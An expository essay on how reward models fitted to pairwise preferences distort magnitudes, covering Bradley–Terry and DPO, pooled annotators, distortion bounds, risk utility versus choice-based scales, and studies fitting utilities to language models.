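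The same happens to the brilliant, decent and harmful answers. If people always rank them in that order and compare each pair equally often, a penalty on the squares of the scores puts the decent answer exactly halfway between the other two. This follows from symmetry, since reversing the ranking and flipping the sign of every score leaves the problem unchanged. People who value the decent answer at 0.7 and people who value it at 0.3 would both get a reward model that scores it at 0.5.

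Log-odds also give a lot of weight to small changes near certainty. Raising an answer's share of wins from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to its lead, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this is a particular problem for DPO, which has no separate reward model to regularise. If one answer has won every comparison with another, a model that minimises DPO's loss never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty for drifting from the original model.

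Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model still works when the labels are unanimous. However, an answer that recommends a fatal dose and one that contains a spelling mistake still count equally if both lose every comparison.

### Differences that are hard to notice

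Besides overstating trivial differences, a reward model can understate serious ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those where the difference is hard to spot. A fluent answer with a subtle but dangerous error might win half its comparisons with a correct one. Bradley–Terry would then give them equal scores.

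In Xing's model, the log-odds that i beats j are

η + β × (R(i) − R(j))

where R is the value people would assign after careful thought. β is higher when they pay more attention or the difference is easier to detect, and η is a bias towards one option, perhaps because of its format or position. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair, whereas the usual model has one β for all pairs and no bias.

Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry score fits exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared options. In the original example, going from A to B, from B to C and back to A gives 2.197 + 0.405 − 2.602 = 0. The sum is always zero when β is constant, because the differences in value cancel around the cycle, but it is usually not zero when β varies between pairs.

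The fit can then reverse the true ranking. Here is one of Xing's examples, with A, B and C worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Gap in value | β | Log-odds | Wins for the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first. B's advantage over C is easy to see, and the resulting wins raise its score above A's.

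Passing the cycle test does not prove that the scores measure value either. If annotators consistently favor concise answers, for example, a Bradley–Terry model can represent their choices perfectly by adding a bonus for concision to each answer's score.

More labels of the same kind would not separate value from attention, because even without any bias we can estimate only the product of β and the gap in value from them. Xing shows that if biases can also vary freely between pairs, any set of values is consistent with any set of frequencies.

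Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to find out which option is better. Xing proves that if the product is 0.1 and the chance of error must be at most 5%, at least 324 labels are necessary. Halving β roughly quadruples this number.

Xing applied the cycle test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cyclic differences, which no set of scores can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. A gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if a Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. But the misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per comparison. Treating ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence against the model, and pooling different users and questions could also produce cycles. The test suggests that Bradley–Terry is a good approximation for these votes, but it is not evidence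 that varying attention explains the errors.

A second dataset gives clearer evidence that sensitivity varies between people. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their pooled choices followed a logistic curve, which supports the idea that choice frequencies can reveal distances. But the slope, which corresponds to β, was six times as high for the most sensitive participant as for the least.

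The average response time in these trials fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times can therefore help identify close comparisons, but judging angles is much simpler than judging text. Kaufmann and colleagues got poor results when they used response times to train reward models on real preferences between texts.

### Pooling people who disagree

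Reward models usually learn from many annotators. If 60 people prefer X to Y by 1 unit and 40 prefer Y to X by 10, Y is better by 3.4 units on average. But if everyone votes for the option they prefer, X wins 60% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model scores X higher than Y by log 1.5, or about 0.405. The difference in scores would be the same if the 40 people preferred Y by only 0.1 units, in which case X would be better by 0.56 units on average.

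Errors in people's choices can help the model rank the options correctly. If everyone instead chooses with logistic noise and β = 1, the 60 people with a weak preference choose X only 73% of the time, while the other 40 almost always choose Y. X then wins 43.9% of the votes, and the model gives Y a lead of 0.25. The order is right, but the lead is a small fraction of the true average difference. The lead would hardly change if the 40 people preferred Y by 100 units instead of 10, because they already choose Y almost every time.

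Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they apply. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is extremely valuable to the other users, but a reward model trained on everyone's votes would favour leaving it out.

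They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank options by Borda count, the average share of wins that Joppen and Fürnkranz's program also used to rank moves. Ignoring regularisation, each option's predicted number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual wins.

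A Borda count can rank one option first even when another beats every rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes the same problem for reward models. For example, suppose 60 people rank X first, Y second and Z third, while 40 rank Y first, Z second and X third. X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, so it averages 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, so it averages 70% and comes first, though X would come first if Z were removed.

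This isn't necessarily a bad result, because everyone ranks Y first or second and it may well have the highest average value. But the ranking of X and Y depends on whether developers included Z. People can also manipulate the ranking. If X's 60 supporters falsely say that they prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate falls to 40% and X wins. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic conditions for combining people's preferences.

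Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches the order of the average values if people's deviations from the average are independent for each option and have the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition guarantees only the order. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it because people disagree much more about that information than about most other content.

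No other method can always find the right order from this kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it, because the two versions of the 60–40 example produce identical votes but have different best options. Telling them apart would require an additional measure of intensity, such as willingness to pay.

### How much value can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the results can be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a language model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had.

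The results assume that each person's utilities are between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses with logistic noise and the same β. They also assume unlimited comparisons from different people, each between two independently drawn answers. They cover one question at a time, so they leave out errors in generalising from one question to another.

The main quantity in their results is

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

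If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible answers. Nash learning, which uses winning probabilities instead of a reward, achieves this limit exactly. Ordinary training with a Bradley–Terry reward has a distortion of at most D² if the language model can move freely away from the original, but its worst case is strictly above D, and at least about β when β is large. DPO gives the same results as ordinary training in this setting.

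| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, which corresponds to a larger β. When β is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so each vote reflects the strength of the preference fairly well. As β grows, the curve flattens for stronger preferences, so a very strong preference affects the votes little more than a moderate one.

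The proof that no method can do better than D uses a group designed to be hard to satisfy. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people value answer a at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value a at 0 and all others at 0.1. Each minority member's preference is ten times as strong as a majority member's but has only about four times as much effect on the votes. Every pair of answers therefore splits almost exactly 50–50, so a can't be identified from the comparisons. But a is worth 0.2 on average and every other answer is worth 0.08, so a method that must guess among many answers will usually lose more than half of the possible value.

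Developers normally limit how far a language model can drift from the original. Under such a limit, Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most D, but the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, people mostly compare answers a and b with a popular third answer, c, and rarely with each other. The Bradley–Terry model fits the many comparisons with c at the expense of accuracy on a and b, and ranks b above a even though a has a much higher average utility. This does no harm if the language model can give c. But if the original model almost never gives c, the limit on drift leaves only a and b as likely answers, and training favors b. If developers choose comparison pairs in a correlated way, the distortion of ordinary training can be unbounded for any β.

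These results are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not measure how much utility is lost on real datasets. The exponential result also requires comparisons drawn from a very different mix of answers than the original language model produces. Developers often collect comparisons of that model's own answers. In that case, the only known lower bound on ordinary training's distortion is the one that already applies without a limit on drift.

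### What better data can repair

Many of these problems have at least partial remedies. If one person compared every pair many times and chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the fit would recover their utilities up to an added constant, as Gölz and colleagues note. For a pair that splits 80–20, 100 labels give an estimated lead of 1.39 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.25. If all the labels come from one person, that lead reflects how consistent the person is, but if they come from 100 people, it also reflects how much those people agree. Repeated labels are also expensive. Xiao and colleagues point out that a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation.

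Choosing which pairs to compare carefully can improve a model's accuracy without requiring more labels. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues chose the losing answers to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the gaps between answers were large, but not when they were too small for the model to learn the order. To recover magnitudes, developers should also avoid comparing only answers that are far apart, because unanimous labels don't determine the distance between them. Intermediate answers can connect the extremes through pairs on which people sometimes choose differently.

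Sun and colleagues suggest letting annotators compare answers to different questions. This could help estimate the exchange rate between the medicine question and the birthday poem, if annotators judged which answer was more valuable. If they judged only how well each answer responded to its own question, they could rate a perfect poem as equal to a perfect answer about medicine.

Modeling annotators individually can prevent the majority's preferences from hiding a minority's, but it requires data that link several choices by the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that separate pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if half of people rank X above Y above Z and the other half have the opposite ranking, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose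 at random. Complete rankings distinguish the two cases because the divided population produces only two of the six possible orders, while random choice produces all six.

But each person's scores would still have their own unit, so averaging across people requires an assumption about whether a wider spread reflects stronger preferences or more consistent choices.

When developers don't know who supplied each label, they can train a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness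 fell only from 68% to 66%. The range shows that people or criteria disagree, but choosing answers by its low end does not always pick the one with the highest average value.

Developers can also check a reward model's calibration on comparisons held out from training. If answers with a predicted 90% chance of winning win only 75% of the time, the scores are too far apart. The simplest correction multiplies all the scores by one number. This makes the predicted frequencies more accurate, but does not change where the decent answer falls between the harmful and brilliant ones. Correcting its position requires separate checks on close and distant pairs, with enough repeated labels to measure how often each answer wins.

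Another approach is to anchor the scores with judgments of individual answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to determine which part of the scale the answer belongs in. This can stop a bad answer from getting a high score just because it beat a worse one. Across four benchmarks, adding these labels changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction, but the benchmarks mainly test whether a model prefers the right answer. The labels also don't establish whether "normal" is closer to "good" or to "bad".

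Calibration also cannot correct for differences in how strongly people feel. In the group where 60 people slightly prefer X and 40 strongly prefer Y, a lead of 0.405 for X correctly predicts that X will win 60% of new votes, even though Y has the higher average value.

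## Whether a scale fitted to choices predicts choices between lotteries

A well-calibrated reward model predicts how often people choose one sure answer over another. Averaging its scores requires also assuming that the same scores describe how people choose between gambles. That assumption can be false even for one person whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

### Three scales

At least three scales could describe how someone values outcomes A, B and C. The choice-noise scale comes from how often they choose each outcome over another. The strength-of-preference scale represents how much more they want one sure outcome than another. The risk-utility scale, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assigns values to the outcomes so that the person chooses the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.

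These scales can rank the outcomes in the same order and still put B in different places. Suppose C is 0 and A is 1 on all of them, and the person considers the improvement from C to B as large as the improvement from B to A. Then B is at 0.5 on the strength-of-preference scale. If their risk utility is the square root of strength of preference, B's risk utility is √0.5, or about 0.707, so they prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain only when the chance of A is above 70.7%. If they also choose A over B in 90% of trials and B over C in 60%, their Bradley–Terry scores put B at 0.156, as in the earlier example.

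This person would rather have B than a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, but an adviser who averaged strengths of preference, or Bradley–Terry scores, would recommend the gamble. The adviser's numbers may be accurate, but they don't measure what determines the person's choices under risk.

### The dispute in economics

The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's measurable utility differs from the older concept of the same name. Nineteenth-century economists meant an amount of satisfaction, which a person could judge by introspection, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles. The two methods need not give the same result.

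Let v be a person's strength-of-preference scale and g any strictly increasing function. If the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of g(v), then g(v) is their risk utility and they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This holds whether g is a square root, a square or a straight line, so the axioms don't imply that v and the risk utility are the same scale. Answers to questions about sure outcomes don't establish that they are the same either, because those answers don't depend on g.

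James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed in 1982 to measure how far g is from a straight line. Their index of relative risk aversion is

−g″(v) / g′(v)

which is zero when g is straight and positive when the person is more cautious than their strength of preference alone would explain. This can reverse the usual description of someone's attitude to risk. A person who is indifferent between $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing looks neutral towards risk. But if $25 feels halfway from nothing to $100, and strength of preference rises with the square root of money, $50 is at 0.707 and the gamble averages only 0.5. Relative to how much they want the money, this person likes risk.

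The economist John Harsanyi argued that the risks people will take to get an outcome show how important it is to them, provided they neither enjoy nor dislike gambling for its own sake. He proved in 1955 that if the preferences of individuals and of society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. He took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare.

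Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem adds up risk utilities, which may not measure welfare. Suppose one policy gives two people a welfare of 0.25 each, and another gives them 0 and 0.64. The second has more total welfare, 0.64 to 0.5. But if risk utility is the square root of welfare, the first has the higher sum of utilities, 1 to 0.8. John Weymark reviewed the debate in 1991 and sided with Sen, concluding that the theorem shows how we can represent society's preferences, but not that the numbers in the sum are amounts of welfare.

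To predict choices between lotteries, we need to know whether g is nearly straight for real people and real outcomes, which we can learn only from evidence. We can do this without deciding which scale to call "utility".

### Human choices under risk

In a study published in 1997, Ale Smidts asked Dutch farmers to judge differences between potato prices and to choose between gambles on those prices. Smidts compared the scales fitted to each set of answers and concluded that strength of preference and attitude to risk were related but distinct. A scale that measured only how much the farmers valued each price would therefore have mispredicted some of their choices between gambles.

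Part of the gap may come from how people treat probabilities. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a value of 0 and winning 4,000 has a value of 1, preferring the guaranteed 3,000 implies that 3,000 is worth more than 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that a quarter of the value of 3,000 is less than 0.2, so 3,000 is worth less than 0.8. At least 45% of participants must have given both answers, and no risk-utility scale fits both. Together the answers violate the independence axiom, because the second question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four.

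Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory accounts for this by letting people give probabilities more or less weight than they should. Under a weighting curve they estimated in 1992, a 50% chance counts as about 42%. Suppose someone follows this curve and otherwise averages strengths of preference, with B at 0.5. They are indifferent between B and a gamble that gives about a 65% chance of A and otherwise C, so an interviewer using the standard gamble would record B's value as 0.65. But that value is wrong for gambles with small probabilities. If they get C whenever they don't win, they consider a 10% chance of B as good as a 2.6% chance of A, whereas a value of 0.65 predicts 6.5%.

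Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker tested this explanation in 2007. They measured the value of money both from choices between gambles and from direct judgments of strength of preference. When they corrected the scale from gambles for probability weighting, it agreed well with the scale from direct judgments. This is good evidence for a common scale of value, at least for money. But it doesn't justify averaging values on that scale using the stated probabilities, since people in the experiment did not weight outcomes that way.

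### Noise in choices between lotteries

Researchers who fit a scale to risky choices also have to decide where the noise comes from. In a 1965 survey, Luce and Patrick Suppes distinguished models in which a person's values are fixed and only their choices vary from models in which the values themselves vary. Both kinds of model can produce the Bradley–Terry formula for choices between sure outcomes, but they can give different probabilities for choices between gambles.

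The probability of choosing one lottery over another is commonly predicted by applying the logistic function to the difference in their expected utilities. Chen and Liu did this for simulated people, and *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) uses the same formula for language models. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that this method can predict that more risk-averse people are more likely to choose the riskier lottery.

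Here is an example with a standard family of utility functions,

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where a higher r means more risk aversion and r = 1 stands for the logarithm. The person chooses between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or $2.

| r | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Takes the gamble (β = 20) | Takes the gamble after rescaling (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.47 | 90% | 67% |
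| 2 | $3.33 | 27% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.77 | 34% | 6% |
| 5 | $2.38 | 47% | 1% |

As r rises from 2 to 5, the gamble becomes worth less to the person, yet the predicted chance of taking it rises from 27% to 47%, because the formula moves all the values closer together while the noise stays the same size. A choice frequency of 34% therefore fits both r = 1.6 and r = 3. The last column sets the value of $2 to 0 and the value of $10 to 1 before adding noise, much as Chen and Liu do, and this removes the problem in this example.

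Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a random-parameter model instead, in which r varies from one occasion to the next and the person makes no other errors. In the example, the gamble is better when r is below about 1.35, so the chance that the person takes it is the chance that r is below 1.35 on that occasion. This chance falls as the person's typical r rises.

If all human error were of this kind, comparisons between sure amounts of money would not show how far apart the amounts are in value. More money is better at every value of r, so a person would always choose $10 over $4 and $4 over $2. Measuring these distances requires noise in people's choices between sure outcomes, and that noise must have the right connection to their choices under risk.

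Noise can even hide which of two outcomes is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that choice frequencies reveal no preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. One person's preference for A over B could vary across occasions as it did across the earlier group of 60 and 40 people, with a value of +1 on 60% of occasions and −10 on the other 40%. That person would usually choose A even though B is better on average.

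Response times can help if people decide faster when their momentary preference is stronger. Call that preference v, and suppose that by every time limit, at least as many trials have ended in a choice of A as in a choice of B. Then for every size z, a preference for A of at least z is at least as common as an equally strong preference for B. The average of v is

∫ [P(v ≥ z) − P(v ≤ −z)] dz, taken over all z > 0

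and nothing in this integral is negative, so A is at least as good as B on average. In the example, the choices of B would be fast and the choices of A slow. The condition would fail, and a researcher would know not to conclude that A is better.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared. Suppose half of all trials of A against C have ended in a choice of A by 1.2 seconds, but half of all trials of B against C have not ended in a choice of B until 1.8 seconds. The shorter time corresponds to a larger average gap in value over C, so A must be better than B. This method gives information about distances without assuming a logistic curve or a bell curve, but the distances are still between sure outcomes. Using them for gambles still requires assuming that g is straight.

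### A lottery test on language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of these questions, including questions about lotteries. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and combined the answers into a choice frequency.

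They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average value and spread. They tested about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the fitted values predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of pairs held out from the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. This is strong evidence of a consistent ranking, but it doesn't test the distances between values, because any transformation that preserves their order would make the same predictions.

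The lottery test depends on the distances between fitted values. Mazeika and colleagues treated each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, as one more item for the model to compare, so each lottery got its own fitted value. They compared this value with the average of the fitted values of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by probability. If $100 has a value of 0.8 and nothing has a value of −0.4, the average is 0.2. If the lottery's own fitted value is 0.5, the error is 0.3.

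The error was smaller in more capable models. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of −0.87 between the error and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also tested lotteries without stated probabilities, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election, whose value should be roughly the average of the values of victories by particular candidates. For these lotteries, the correlation between the error and MMLU scores was −0.68.

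Mazeika and colleagues present the results for individual models only as points on a scatter plot. For lotteries with stated probabilities, the plot's error axis runs from 0.3 to 1.0. Most fitted utilities are between about −3 and 3, so an error of 0.3 would be small compared with the gap between a catastrophe and a great benefit, but large compared with many differences between everyday outcomes. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, current models would have smaller errors, but we can't infer the size of those errors from a correlation.

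The correlation between capability and declining error also has several possible explanations. More capable models might come closer to maximising expected utility. They might also understand percentages better, or answer more consistently, which would reduce the error in every fitted value.

Another difficulty is that lotteries over similar outcomes barely test the scale. Suppose the true risk utility is the square root of the fitted value. A coin toss between outcomes at 0.5 and 0.7 is then as good as a sure outcome at 0.596, and averaging the fitted values gives 0.6. For a coin toss between 0 and 1, the correct figure is 0.25, but averaging gives 0.5. A low average error could therefore come mostly from lotteries over similar outcomes. Comparing it with the error from evenly spaced values in the same order would show how much the fitted distances improve the predictions.

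### Order effects and forced choices

Language models often favour whichever option is listed first, or whichever is second. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" when they offered it $3,000 or a car, and "A" again when they swapped the two. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and doing so improved the fitted values' predictions of held-out choices for a wide range of models.

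Averaging choice frequencies over the two presentation orders corrects the ranking of outcomes more reliably than the distances between them. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing an option equal its lead in value, plus 4 if it comes first and minus 4 if it comes second. For leads of 1, 2 and 4, the averaged frequencies are 52%, 56% and 75%, which convert back to log-odds of 0.08, 0.23 and 1.10. The ranking is still right, but the largest lead now looks more than 13 times the smallest, instead of four times. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, rather than the frequencies, would recover 1, 2 and 4 exactly. That requires the model's actual probabilities for "A" and "B", because ten samples in each order will often all be the same letter, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

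Forcing a choice can also make a negligible preference look substantial. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries with two rating scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that added one.

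The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Developers may have trained it to answer that way, and a model can choose a neutral option despite having a slight preference. But a slight preference is very different from a ten-to-one ratio. As with the typing error, a small difference that consistently decides a forced choice looks large on a choice-noise scale.

The formula for exchange rates magnifies such errors. Mazeika and colleagues fit the value of saving N lives in a country with the curve

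U(N) = a × ln N + b

If a is 0.3 for two countries, a difference of 0.69 in b produces an exchange rate of ten to one, because e^(0.69/0.3) is about 10. A modest distortion of the fitted values can therefore change the exchange rate by a factor of several.

### Changes of context

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held when the questions were translated, rephrased, given typing errors or preceded by unrelated computer code. The correlations between the resulting sets of values were high, but particular distances between values can change a lot even when the correlation is high.

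Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five language models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. They fitted a separate Thurstone scale for each context and set "no change" to 0 on all of them. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

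The distances were much less stable. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one value by the other and compared the ratio across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. By model, this median ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable of the two was less stable. In the most extreme 5% of pairs, the ratio changed more than 38-fold on average, though values close to 0 inflate such ratios.

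A change in relative value by a factor of 2.47 can reverse a choice under risk. Suppose B is worth 0.3 times as much as A, relative to no change. A gamble between A and no change is then better than B when A's chance is above 30%. If B's relative value is 2.47 times higher in another context, the threshold rises to 74%. A scale fitted in the first context would therefore give the wrong prediction in the second whenever A's chance is between 30% and 74%.

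Part of the instability may come from the questions, whose outcomes have no fixed baseline, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a language model that assumes researchers have already cured cancer might assign little value to news of a cure. Asking the model to write a news article could change such assumptions without changing its values. But whatever caused the shift, we need a scale that works in that context to predict choices there.

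Asking for magnitudes directly doesn't remove the inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. They asked for the most this person would pay for each flight, hotel room or apartment, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it and another equally attractive. If the person would pay at most $300 for one room and $220 for another, and both cost the same, the required change should be $80.

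Ford and colleagues let each item take any value and looked for the set of values that best fitted the answers to both kinds of question. Large discrepancies remained after they averaged repeated answers, especially between the two kinds. Risk attitude cannot explain the mismatch, because the questions involved no gambles. These models may have no single strength-of-preference scale to compare with risk utility.

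*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from tests of whether language models choose like consistent consumers. The results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so the survey recommends using these tests to diagnose a particular system rather than as evidence of a stable utility function.

### Risky choices and effort

Some studies start from risky choices instead of comparisons of sure outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered language models contracts whose profit depended on whether the model succeeded at a task. The models' decisions to accept or decline roughly maximised expected utility, given their own estimates of their chances of success. Each model had a fairly consistent threshold for accepting, and all were averse to risk. This suggests that a risk-utility scale can describe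 some of their choices, although the only outcomes were amounts of money.

Expected utility worked less well in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), which mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, among gambles with three outcomes. Each gamble corresponds to a point in a triangle with a sure outcome at each corner. If a model maximises expected utility, gambles it finds equally good lie on parallel straight lines, whatever values it gives the outcomes. Gemma's preferences did not fit this pattern even roughly, and prospect theory with typical human settings did no better.

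A model's fitted values may also have little effect on what it does outside such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the newer models also ranked outcomes consistently. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant proposal. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

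Choosing how much effort to put into an entry is also a choice between lotteries, because a better entry has a higher chance of winning. If extra effort raises that chance by ten percentage points, it raises expected utility by a tenth of the difference in value between winning and losing. A model that maximised expected utility would therefore have more reason to make the effort when it valued the prize more. But when other language models judged the entries without knowing the prizes, those written for the preferred outcome won only 51.2% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes an even split).

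The models could have written better entries. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to do well, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may write equally well for any acceptable cause. Either way, the fitted values did not predict how hard the models would work for a better chance of the outcome.

### A test with held-out lotteries

A fairly simple experiment could show whether a scale learned from sure outcomes predicts risky choices. The subject can be a language model or a patient human volunteer.

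1. Choose about 30 outcomes, ranging from very bad to very good.
2. Offer pairs of sure outcomes many times, in both orders, and fit a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone scale. Leave all lotteries out of this fit.
3. Offer choices between lotteries over the same outcomes, with stated probabilities. Set aside half of the lottery pairs, including every repetition of them. Fit a risk-utility scale to the rest.
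4. Use both scales to predict the choices set aside. Estimate a separate noise level for each scale from the lottery choices in step 3, so that neither suffers from having the wrong unit.
5. Give each scale a penalty of −log p for every choice, where p is the probability it gave to the option actually chosen. The scale with the lower average penalty predicts better.

A third set of predictions, made from evenly spaced values in the same order, would show how well the ranking alone predicts choices. Repeating some lottery questions also helps, because the person's own consistency roughly limits how well any scale can predict their choices. If even the risk-utility scale falls well short of that limit, the problem is probably expected utility itself, perhaps because the person doesn't weight outcomes by their stated probabilities.

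The choice of lotteries matters as much as their number. If one lottery stochastically dominates another, every scale with the right order predicts the same choice. Many gambles without dominance also fail to distinguish between scales. Suppose B's risk utility is 0.707 but the scale from sure outcomes puts it at 0.5. If A's chance in the gambles is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the wrong scale still predicts 79% of an error-free person's choices, because the two scales predict different choices only when A's chance is between 50% and 70.7%. Researchers should report results separately for the gambles on which the scales' predictions differ.

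If the risk-utility scale predicts the held-out choices better than the scale from sure outcomes, a further fit can show how the two are related. This fit sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 on the scale from sure outcomes, then raises every value to the same power k (0.5 in the square-root example). With only one outcome between the worst and the best, some k will always fit, but with 28 of them this is a demanding test. If a single k predicts the held-out choices as well as the risk-utility scale does, a few gambles are enough to correct a scale learned from thousands of sure comparisons. If every outcome needs a different correction, researchers would have to use separate gambles to place each one.

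## How much reward magnitudes matter when training language models

A reward scale that mispredicts people's choices between gambles might still be good enough for training a language model. If the model could learn to give the best answer to every prompt, only the order of the rewards would matter. Magnitudes also matter in practice because developers penalise the model for changing too much, and because a single model has to answer every prompt.

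### The penalised objective

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that a reference model gives answer y to some prompt. The reference is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. Let π(y) be the same probability for the model in training. Developers usually maximise

(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward and KL, the divergence from the reference model, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) under π. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the consistency of people's choices.

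To solve this, we can write r(y) as β × log e^(r(y)/β) and combine the two terms:

−β × average under π of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each product by Z gives a set of probabilities,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best model. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

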